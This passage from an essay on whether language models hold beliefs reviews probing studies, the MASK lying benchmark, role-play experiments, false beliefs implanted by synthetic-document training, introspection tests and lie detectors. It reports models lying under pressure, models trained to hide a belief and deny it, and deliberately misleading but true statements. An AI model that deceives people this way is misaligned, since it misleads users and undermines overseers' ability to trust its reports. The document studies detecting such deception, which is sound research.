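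None of the four standards requires access. Herrmann and Levinstein want to detect deception, and they note that true beliefs would help a model deceive as well as inform. A state could therefore meet every standard even if the model's output contradicted it. Stich's test also allows this, because it applies only to cooperative speakers.

The evidence that models meet the standards is mixed so far. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark (2023) changed activations that seemed to represent a statement as true, to see whether the model would become more likely to call it false. This is a narrow test of use. Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction that represents truth can differ between positive and negative statements about cities, which counts against uniformity. One group's probes had seemed over 80 per cent accurate, but their accuracy fell to between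 40 and 60 per cent when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not".

The accuracy standard makes it hard to tell whether a model's beliefs could be mostly false. If researchers accept a state as a belief only when it is usually right, they cannot cite its accuracy as a discovery about the model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the standard to Davidson's principle of charity. They apply it only to subjects on which a model should have true beliefs. They hope that a method that meets the standard there can be used to find false beliefs on other subjects. This could reveal a model's errors about economics or medicine, but not that the model was wrong about nearly everything.

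### One degree of belief behind many answers

Researchers can also study the behavioural side of belief, without looking at activations. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single degree of belief could explain a model's answers to different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases of each of three kinds: patients who might have kidney disease, games where players try to identify a hidden werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. The model answered 16 questions about each case, of which one required a numerical probability, two required a choice among five grades, and 13 required a decision.

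Let *z* be the model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease. The log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Smolin and Wilder assume that:

log odds of recommending a test = α + β × log odds of *z*

The numbers α and β depend on the question, and β is always positive, so a higher *z* never makes the model less likely to recommend a test. The model tends to change its answer when the log odds of *z* equal −α/β, the threshold at which it is equally likely to recommend a test or not.

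Some questions included an instruction to act only if the probability was above a threshold, and others offered an equivalent bet. The table shows an invented model that follows such instructions without bias but with some randomness, with *z* = 30 per cent and β = 2.

| Threshold in the instructions | Equivalent bet | Chance that it recommends a test |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | 42% |
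| 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | 75% |
| 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | 94% |
| 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | 99% |

For the most capable models Smolin and Wilder tested, a value of *z* inferred from some answers predicted the others well, putting pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was presented as a bet.

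On Dennett's account, this is good evidence that the capable models have beliefs about these cases. Marta would do badly on this test, because what she says about the footbridge does not predict which way she walks. But the test measures only consistency. Smolin and Wilder infer *z* from the model's answers, so a model that was wrong about every patient could still do well. They also studied only single decisions, and they accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

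Their work also bears on whether a model's beliefs belong to the network or to the conversation. They had two models reason about a patient's case several times and give several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A model's belief about a patient therefore seems to belong partly to the conversation, although answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict those given after another.

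### States that a model can put into words

Access is hard to test by asking questions, because a model will produce an answer whether or not it reports anything inside. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for states that it was ready to put into words. They measured how a small change in the activations *h* at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, from which the model computes its next token. They took the average over many positions in 1,000 texts:

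*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final)/∂*h*(ℓ)

Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves a general readiness to produce a word, either immediately or later. The method gives each word in the model's vocabulary its own direction in the activations. Usually no more than about 25 of these directions are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that these directions make up the "J-space".

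When researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" was active in the J-space just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced it with "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then divided the model's representation of various concepts into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The part inside accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the representation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent when they swapped the part outside.

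Another of their experiments resembles Stich's example of grammar. They gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective, and it correctly continued with "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" did not appear in the J-space. When they asked beforehand what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the J-space as the model read the same passage, and it answered correctly. In the first case, the model had used a grammatical distinction without being ready to name it. But unlike Stich's untrained speaker, it could name the distinction when asked, so it is more like the men who might have noticed enlarged pupils if questioned.

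States in the J-space also show some inferential integration. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to give the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers blocked the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost much of its capacity for more complex reasoning. These results suggest that access and integration go together in at least some language models, as they usually do in people.

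The method is approximate, and it finds concepts rather than claims, mainly concepts that correspond to a single token. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" became active, but someone can think of an orange without believing anything about it. To find an accessible belief, researchers would need to find a state that represents a whole claim as true and that the model can put into words.

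### The case against belief

Some critics deny that anything in a language model could be a belief, because the model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, yet people track the truth about many things. Plantinga draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. To settle the matter, both the critics and Plantinga would have to examine what training or selection produced, not just what it rewards. Othello-GPT shows that training for prediction can produce more than a list of likely sequences.

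Another objection is that a model's words have no meaning for it, because it has learned them only from text. One possible reply draws on causal theories of content, which allow a person to get her idea of an elm from other people. A model may likewise get its ideas from the people who wrote its training text. It is disputed whether that connection is close enough to give the model's words meaning. A probe cannot settle the dispute, because a state can vary with the truth of sentences about elms without being about elms.

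The objection from role play is harder to answer. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the World Cup in 2022. It says that France are the champions, just as a person who sincerely believed this would. They think the chatbot is only playing a well-informed person from 2018, and that it makes little sense to say the chatbot literally believes anything.

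They were writing about networks that had not yet had the further training that gives a chatbot its usual character. When the same character appears in most conversations and its answers fit together as well as those Smolin and Wilder studied, it is harder to say how playing a believer differs from being one. On a dispositional account of belief, there may be no difference. Someone who thinks belief requires a stored representation can still ask whether a single state produces all the answers, or whether the model works out each time what such a character would say.

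The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that a language model contains a subject who could hold beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin report his argument that each run of the network has too little connection to the next beyond the text of the conversation and the unchanging weights. They reply that attention also passes on many internal states, such as the one for "rabbit". This is a good reply to the objection about continuity, but a system can carry states forward without having beliefs.

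Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe. On this view, Captain Rook believes that the Earth is flat only as a character in a novel might, and the chatbot has no beliefs whose truth ratio we could calculate. But the state that leads Rook to go west across the Pacific is not part of the story, so researchers could look for it with a probe, change it and see whether he takes a different route.

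## Experiments in which a model's encodings and statements disagree

Captain Rook's claims about a flat Earth and his route for a round one are both text that the model wrote, so they do not show what its activations encode. Several research groups have looked inside models for information that the models' statements omit or contradict. A model that encodes a fact but never states it need not have said anything false. If it sincerely asserts the opposite of what it encodes, its statement and its encoding conflict on that one matter. Broad false belief would require the model to sincerely assert falsehoods on most subjects while its internal states stayed accurate.

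### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

Much of this research goes back to an experiment by Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They collected 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They usually made the false sentences by taking a true one and swapping in a value that belonged to something else, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran the sentences through two models with about seven billion weights each, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA 2-7b. They then trained a probe to tell true sentences from false ones using the activations for five of the subjects, and tested it on the sixth.

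At the best layer, the probe correctly classified about 71 per cent of the sentences for OPT and 83 per cent for LLaMA 2. When the researchers showed OPT a few labelled examples and asked it to judge new sentences, it judged only about 54 per cent correctly. OPT's activations therefore carried information about truth that OPT hardly used in its own judgements.

Despite the title, the model made no claims in this part of the experiment, because the researchers had supplied the sentences. They also tested the probe on 245 sentences that OPT had written, about half of which were true. The probe classified only 56 to 64 per cent of these correctly, depending on the layer. Its accuracy rose to 71 per cent at best when the researchers required a higher score before counting a sentence as true.

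Even when the probe correctly identifies one of these sentences as false, the model may not have represented the falsehood before writing it. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a model generates one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", it is likely to continue with "dwarf planet", which makes the sentence false because other dwarf planets are smaller. Its activations might reflect the mistake only at the end of the sentence.

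Azaria and Mitchell acknowledge that they used only English and tested sentences one at a time, whereas a real answer may mix true and false ones. They also did not distinguish sentences that a model represents as false from those it is unsure about. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied that difference in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared a linear probe's predictions with the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. When they asked whether the singer Sting was a police officer, one model gave "yes" a high probability, while the probe favoured "no".

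The table shows how often GPT-J and its probe were right on three sets of questions.

| Source of the answer | Questions from web searches | Science exam questions | Claims to judge true or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| The probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| A weighted average of the two | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

The average did better than the probe on the science questions because the model and the probe did well on different questions. In many other disagreements, the model was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure. Liu and colleagues use "deception" only for cases in which the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, and they do not mean the word to imply intention. Such cases were common only for the true-or-false claims, where the probe also made many mistakes.

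The probe also had the advantage of learning from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on such examples, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points. They used only one form of prompt in each experiment and think a better prompt might greatly change the result for the true-or-false claims. GPT-J's answers about those claims were no better than guesses, so they are poor evidence of what it believed.

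Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoided some of these problems by comparing many answers to the same question. They tested Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, in versions with seven to nine billion weights, on about 1,700 questions about facts that are hard to guess, such as who wrote a certain book. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct one if it was missing. Another language model marked the answers.

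They then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and defined the model's knowledge as:

K = pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score / all pairs

Researchers can score an answer by the probability that the model will write it, or by the probability that the model will reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. A probe gives a third score, based on the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues say that the model has "hidden knowledge" if the probe's K is clearly higher than the K for any score based on the model's output.

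They asked Gemma 2 which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
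| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Gemma 2 is most likely to write "BMW", but the probe scores both correct answers above all the incorrect ones.

The probe's K was higher than that of any output-based score for all three models and all four types of question. The advantage averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For about 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

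Asking the model to check an answer always revealed more knowledge than measuring how likely the model was to write that answer. Access to knowledge can therefore depend on the task, as D.F.'s access to the slope of a line did. But ranking an answer first is not the same as representing it as true. The probe ranked "Volvo" above all the incorrect answers but gave it only an 8 per cent chance of being correct.

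The method needs so much computation that Gekhman and colleagues did not try larger models. They also tested each fact alone, without checking for related knowledge. A single marking error can change whether a ranking counts as perfect.

These experiments mostly provide evidence that models can encode correct answers without stating them. Never producing such an answer does not by itself give a model a false belief. When Gemma writes "BMW", there may also be a conflict between belief and encoding on that one question, but only if Gemma believes what it writes and represents the correct answer as true. The experiments also provide no evidence of broad false belief. The models failed on many questions, but the researchers had chosen difficult ones, so the failures do not show how often the models are wrong in general.

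### Pressure to say something false

A model may also state a fact when simply asked about it but deny it when the task gives it a reason to. To measure how often this happens, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote 1,500 test cases and tested 30 models on them. Each case concerns an easily verified claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4 per cent). One prompt pressures the model to say something false, for example because the truth would spoil a press statement. Other prompts ask about the same claim neutrally.

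The researchers asked the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no claims, added two indirect questions. They treated consistent answers as the model's belief. If the model contradicted that belief under pressure, they counted the statement as a lie. They did not count evasive answers as lies, or cases in which the model had no consistent belief.

Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. None of the models whose full results Ren and colleagues show was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

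MASK compares two sets of statements and doesn't examine activations, so it can't show that a model encoded the truth while saying something false. In a separate experiment, Ren and colleagues made two small models somewhat more honest by changing their activations, but they did not use activations to find out what any model believed.

Some evidence suggests that the models were not simply confused. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, the researchers removed the pressure and asked whether it had lied. Its replies agreed with their verdict 83.6 per cent of the time. Their automatic marking also agreed with human marking in 86.4 per cent of 150 examples. But they did not test whether the models intended to mislead anyone. They assumed this intention because they had written the prompts so that a false answer would plausibly mislead someone.

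If the models were lying, they believed one thing and said another. Such a lie does not reduce the share of a model's beliefs that are true, just as a salesman does not come to believe a faulty car is reliable by saying so. Pressure would create a false belief only if it persuaded the model, which Ren and colleagues tried to prevent by leaving out prompts that offered supposed new evidence. Their results are therefore evidence about honesty, and even a model that lied in every case could have mostly true beliefs.

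### Playing a character from the past

Some MASK prompts give the model a persona, which makes it harder to say whose belief a statement expresses. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes to study this question in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. The models played ten historical figures and five typical people of some period. The historical figures included Charles Darwin, who would have accepted the false claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light.

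For each character, the researchers prepared 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Since both sets are false, a difference between them is more likely to come from the character than from a general change in how the model represents falsehoods.

The simplest way they created a character was with an instruction, which alone made Llama identify itself as the character every time they asked. They also gave models up to 32 biographical facts, or trained them on 300 answers written in character. A longer method, which they call Open Character Training, trains a model on a description of the character's voice and outlook, and then on the model's reflections about itself as that character.

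For comparison, the researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Probes scored each statement's truth on a scale where 0 was the average for ordinary false statements and 1 the average for true ones. The researchers also had the models assert falsehoods, then challenged the models or asked them questions whose answers depended on those falsehoods. The table gives the results for Llama.

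| Training | Rise in truth score of falsehoods | Stands by them when challenged | Reasons from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because it uses different falsehoods. Its truth score covers only statements that deny historical atrocities or praise people who committed them, while the other two figures also cover other subjects.

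The model trained on 300 answers often withdrew a claim while staying in character. Its truth scores averaged 0.43 for falsehoods the character would have believed and 0.86 for truths the character would have accepted. But the role went beyond performance to some extent. The model stood by 14 per cent of the falsehoods the character would have believed, but only 0.5 per cent of those the character would have rejected. For all 15 characters, the probe also showed a relative shift in favour of the falsehoods that fitted the role.

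Open Character Training had a larger effect. It made Llama 37.5 percentage points more likely than before to deny facts discovered after the character's time, and it raised truth scores for the character's false beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues see this as the point where playing a role starts to turn into adopting a view of the world.

They acknowledge that their probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model represents it as true. They trained the original probe on plain sentences, and when they applied it to statements in a chat with Llama, it worked in deep layers but not in some middle ones. Still, the probe's truth scores correlated weakly (0.21) with behaviour. In the characters they tested, statements with higher scores were more likely to survive a challenge.

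When a model plays Darwin from an instruction or after brief training, its encodings conflict with its beliefs only if it sincerely believes in the aether, and then only on that one matter. The evidence suggests that it usually does not believe this. After Open Character Training, it is more reasonable to attribute a false belief to the model, but the training also moves its internal state in the same direction as its statements. Emergent misalignment affects more topics, yet the truth scores of neutral statements hardly changed. None of these models was wrong about most things while encoding them correctly.

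A model can also change its position during a conversation without taking on a new character. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi, 2026) tested whether sources of varying authority and evidence of varying quality could change four models' answers about 12 health science claims. Some models changed their answers much more easily than others, but none was easily persuaded of a clearly false claim. In two models whose activations were available, these differences were associated with measures of internal uncertainty.

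Those measures show how sure a model is, but not which answer it represents as true. A model that switches to the user's answer may now represent that answer as true, or it may be agreeing with the user while still encoding its original answer. Uncertainty alone cannot distinguish the two. Qi's results are therefore evidence that a model's statements change, but not yet that they conflict with its encodings.

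### Falsehoods put in by training

Researchers can also try to make a model believe something false and then test how deeply it holds the belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's refusal to join a new league, while others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law.

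The researchers compared three ways of implanting a claim in a model. The first was a persuasive instruction, the best of 20 written by another model. The second was an edit to the weights that store a fact. The third was training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, all written as if the claim were true. The researchers mixed these documents with the same number of ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

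One false claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model would use this claim, Slocum and colleagues asked it for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. The instruction and the documents both affected such answers, even when the link to baking temperatures was indirect, but direct editing usually did not.

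The researchers challenged the models by telling them that their training had included something false, asking them to find the errors in a passage, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had only received an instruction often abandoned the claim, while models trained on the documents usually kept it and often tried to convince their opponent. In a further test on Qwen 3 32B, longer reasoning did not generally remove the implanted beliefs.

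Probes also showed that models represented claims from the documents much as they represented genuine knowledge, unless the claims contradicted basic facts about the world. Claims from an instruction looked different from genuine knowledge, which Slocum and colleagues take as a sign that the model still represented them as false.

After training on the false law of gravity, the model used an inverse cube when it solved physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage stating it. This is the reverse of Ellen's case with Spanish grammar. On Schwitzgebel's account, the model would likewise be somewhere between believing the false law and not believing it.

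*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines training with instructions. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents, each accompanied by a statement of the false fact, so that it would learn to believe such facts when they appeared in a prompt. This produced stronger belief than an ordinary instruction, but the model still gave way when someone argued with it over several turns. Training directly on documents about a single fact was more effective.

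Slocum and colleagues used another language model to judge the answers, and excluded those in which the judge could not identify what the tested model believed. For claims about events after the model's original training, they also excluded refusals, which made up half of the original model's responses and a fifth of the trained model's.

When a model follows an instruction to treat a false claim as true but still encodes it as false, its behavior conflicts with its encoding. Successful training on documents that assert a false claim instead makes the model's statements, actions and encodings all agree on the falsehood. That is good evidence that a model can have a false belief, at least in the functional sense that Slocum and colleagues use, but not that it can have one while tracking the same fact correctly.

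The cake example also supports the argument that one belief serves many purposes, since a model that writes code that sets an oven to the wrong temperature will spoil the cakes. The researchers usually implanted one false claim at a time rather than creating broad false belief, and they had the most trouble with claims that conflicted with much of the model's other knowledge.

### A model's account of its own workings

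A model may also give a false account of how it reached a correct answer. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal states represented the approximate size of the sum, another represented its last digit, and together they led to 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

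The model's account is false, but this does not show that the model encoded a true one. The states the researchers traced represented numbers, and a state can represent the last digit of a sum without representing the method that produced it. The confident catcher is different, because her brain does register the angle that she describes wrongly. In the addition case, the model gives a plausible false account of its method in place of a true one. To show that its encodings and statements conflict about the method, researchers would need to find a state that represented the method correctly.

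Other experiments have seemed to show that models can report their internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the evidence is not yet good enough. They say a test of introspection must require information that the model could not get from the prompt alone, and must show that the model represents its own states rather than merely responding to them. A thermostat that rings a bell when its strip bends too far responds to one of its own states, but few people would say it introspects.

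One experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined came from Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who had sorted short descriptions of actions into two groups according to Llama's activations. Some of the actions were wrong, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. After seeing examples from each group, Llama learned to sort new descriptions. But the groups roughly matched right and wrong actions, so Llama could have succeeded just by reading the descriptions. Singh and colleagues used shuffled labels to define groups that depended on the activations but had no such obvious meaning. Llama then did little better than if it had always named the larger group.

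Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment about conflicting beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). The experiment gave models evidence against a fact they had learned in training, such as evidence that the capital of France is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly a model represented each answer, divided the results into three levels and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues trained a probe to make the same prediction from representations of just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", taken from before the model's first layer had processed them. For the original fact, the probe was right 50 per cent of the time with Llama 3 70B, compared with 46 per cent for the model's own predictions. With Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 57 and 48 per cent. The models could therefore have succeeded without inspecting the conflict.

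An experiment Lindsey published separately in 2025 is harder to explain this way. He added a pattern representing a concept to Claude's activations, and Claude sometimes reported that someone had injected a thought, although the prompt contained nothing that could have revealed this. Singh and colleagues obtained similar results with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B. They also tested the models with their activations left alone and a sentence in the prompt saying that the model was obsessed with the concept. Both models often reported an injected thought in this condition as well.

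When Singh and colleagues allowed a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama was near chance at telling the conditions apart, and Qwen usually answered that nothing had happened. Both models may have detected something unusual without representing its source. Singh and colleagues could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey had used. They conclude that these experiments have not established that models introspect, which leaves open whether they do.

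Concept injection experiments do not establish that a model's statements contradict what it encodes about whether a concept was injected. Sometimes the model just fails to report an injection, and when it wrongly reports one, the experiments have not found an internal state that correctly represents whether there was one. They leave open the possibility that a model is wrong about most of its own workings. Such errors could persist because Claude, for example, says it carries the 1 when it adds 36 and 59 but does not use that account to add them. Even so, a model could make these errors about itself while having mostly true beliefs about everything else.

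## How to tell what a disagreement shows

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether she can leave a heater on overnight. It tells her she can, but a probe scores the sentence "This heater is safe to leave on overnight" as false. The chatbot may be lying to make a sale, but there are at least five other explanations, and each predicts different behavior.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A test |
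|---|---|---|
| The probe reads a property that usually goes with truth | The score follows that property even when truth does not | Try true sentences that lack the property and false ones that have it |
| The information is present but unused | Changing the internal state changes nothing that the chatbot does | Change the state and try many tasks |
| The process that produces answers lacks access to the information | The state affects other tasks, but the answer stays wrong even when there is no reason to mislead | Change the state, then ask again where no sale is at stake |
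| The chatbot is speaking in a role | It drops the claim out of character | Tell it to stop playing the part, then ask again |
| The prompt has changed what it takes to be true | It keeps the claim out of character and relies on it elsewhere | Run the probe both with and without the prompt |
| The chatbot is lying | It relies on the truth elsewhere, and its answer depends on whom it could mislead | Change what the customer already knows |

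It makes sense to test the probe first, because if it does not read truth, there may be no conflict to explain.

### Whether the probe reads truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b. The last-layer probe did well on plain sentences about scientific facts, but it was right about only 41 per cent of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. They then added the original scientific sentences and negated sentences about companies to the training data, but the new probes were still right about only 53 per cent of the negated scientific sentences.

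The first probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones. Other probes might learn "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to check online". Researchers cannot rule out every such property by choosing better sentences, because they can only use sentences they can label correctly.

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels by training a probe to give a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to about 1, and to keep both away from one half. When Levinstein and Herrmann used this method on the last layer, the probe met both requirements but was right only 55 per cent of the time. It gave sentences without "not" an average probability of 0.97 and sentences with it an average of 0.04, so it had learned to detect the word "not". A cleverer version would not necessarily find truth either, because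 for any property P, the probability that a sentence is true and has P, and the probability that it is false or lacks P, also add up to 1.

A better approach is to build cases in which true answers lack the suspected property and false answers have it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B simple sums and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They supplied either the right answer in round brackets or a wrong answer in square ones. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they responded more to whether the answer followed the instruction than to whether it was right. The exception did badly on several other tests.

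Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly, and it got perfect scores on this test and two similar ones. But passing such tests rules out only the properties that someone thought to test. With another model, Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes did almost perfectly on all three tests but scored 0.17 for recognising true answers attributed to a character who would deny them.

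### Whether the model uses the information

Even an accurate probe may read information that the model does not use. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle does not believe them, as he shows by buying shares based on his own wrong predictions.

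Following the philosopher Harding, they hold that a state represents something only if the system uses the information it carries. Researchers can test this by changing the chatbot's state so that the probe now scores the heater as safe. If the chatbot still writes exactly what it would have written before, whatever the task, it probably wasn't using the information. If it now leaves the heater out of a list of fire risks but gives the customer the same answer as before, it does use the information, and the question is why the information doesn't affect that answer.

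The chatbot may lack access to the state when it answers, just as many catchers lack access to the angle of their gaze. But a dishonest salesman who calls every heater safe would also give the same answer whichever way the state was set. To separate these explanations, researchers have to remove the reason for lying, for example by asking about the heater in a safety quiz. If the answer is still wrong, that suggests the chatbot lacks access to the state.

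A model's answer to a question about its beliefs does not necessarily describe anything inside it, but the model may still be able to recognise a falsehood it has told. When Anthropic asked models to classify their own statements as truthful or not, the models achieved an average AUROC of 0.82, even though they had learned some of the lies in fine-tuning. The best method the company tried reached 0.88. A model that can recognise its own false statement has some access to the truth, although it may have worked out the answer afresh when it read the statement.

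### Roles and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to test a deception detector. To identify which statements were deceptive, they would have to know what the model believed and intended. In one example from the MASK benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent who assures the president that some documents are secure, although the prompt implies that they are not. MASK would count this as a lie, but Gemini also described how the agent snapped to attention and kept his face calm, as if it were writing a story.

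When the researchers told the model it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always returned to its usual identity. They also asked who would most likely write such prompts, and Gemini often suggested an AI safety researcher. Some of the lies in MASK may therefore be role-play, though a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks.

A different prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. This time it was very hard to get Gemini to say that it was Gemini. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen changed what it believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere, and a researcher who assumed that it still believed what it was found to believe in an earlier conversation would wrongly call the claim a lie.

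Gemini's persistence is not conclusive, because an obedient model might also stay in character for as long as its instructions required. Gemini's activations could provide further evidence. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* measured how readily words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in a model's activations as it answered. In an ordinary model, these words appeared much more when the prompt contained a false fact than when it did not. In a model trained to accept facts from its prompt, false facts did not make these words appear any more than true facts did. We should expect this result if the prompt had changed what the second model took to be true.

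They also rewarded one version of the model for acting on the false fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. They warn that this makes the model's behaviour harder to trust as evidence, since it may have learned only to act as if it believes the fact. Any test of belief would become less trustworthy in the same way if developers trained a model to pass it.

Measures of belief sometimes disagree. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The trained model wrote wrong answers, but it still gave the true option a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. The more wrong the training answers were, the less well a truth probe could tell similar answers from correct ones. Someone who trusted the probe would therefore conclude that the model was coming to believe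 its answers, while someone who trusted the multiple-choice results would disagree. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues treat the disagreement itself as the important fact and call it "internal inconsistency".

### Lying and reflexes

A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, and then play in the garden. This misleads its owner, but the dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is obviously sceptical. If it goes on whining, it probably isn't trying to influence what she thinks. They make the same point about a model that developers trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, which probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

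Researchers could tell the chatbot that the customer has already read a warning about leaving the heater on. A liar would have a reason to change its story, perhaps by claiming that the warning was out of date, while a chatbot with a fixed habit of praising the stock would repeat that the heater was safe.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define lying more broadly, as saying something false while believing it to be false. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and in most families found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They therefore trained 13 models of their own and checked that each relied on its hidden belief in new tasks. One had learned to assume that the user was a woman and to deny knowing it. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the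 feminine form "allée". Asked directly about the user's sex, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew her sex and should deny it, and then did so. The translation is good evidence of belief because the model had no need to keep up its denial there.

They then tested several lie detectors by their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Three detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had typically scored between 81 and 85 per cent when a prompt told ordinary models to lie. On the specially trained models, they scored only 50 to 65 per cent, where guessing would score 50. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 82 per cent, but the researchers had favoured models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney and colleagues admit that researchers can confirm a lie only if they already have some way to detect it, so they can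 test a new detector only on lies that are detectable by other means.

A model can also deceive people when its statements don't conflict with its internal states. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably mislead people with statements that are not false. For example, the chatbot might say that no customer has ever complained about the heater when the shop has not yet sold one.

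### What a person would conclude

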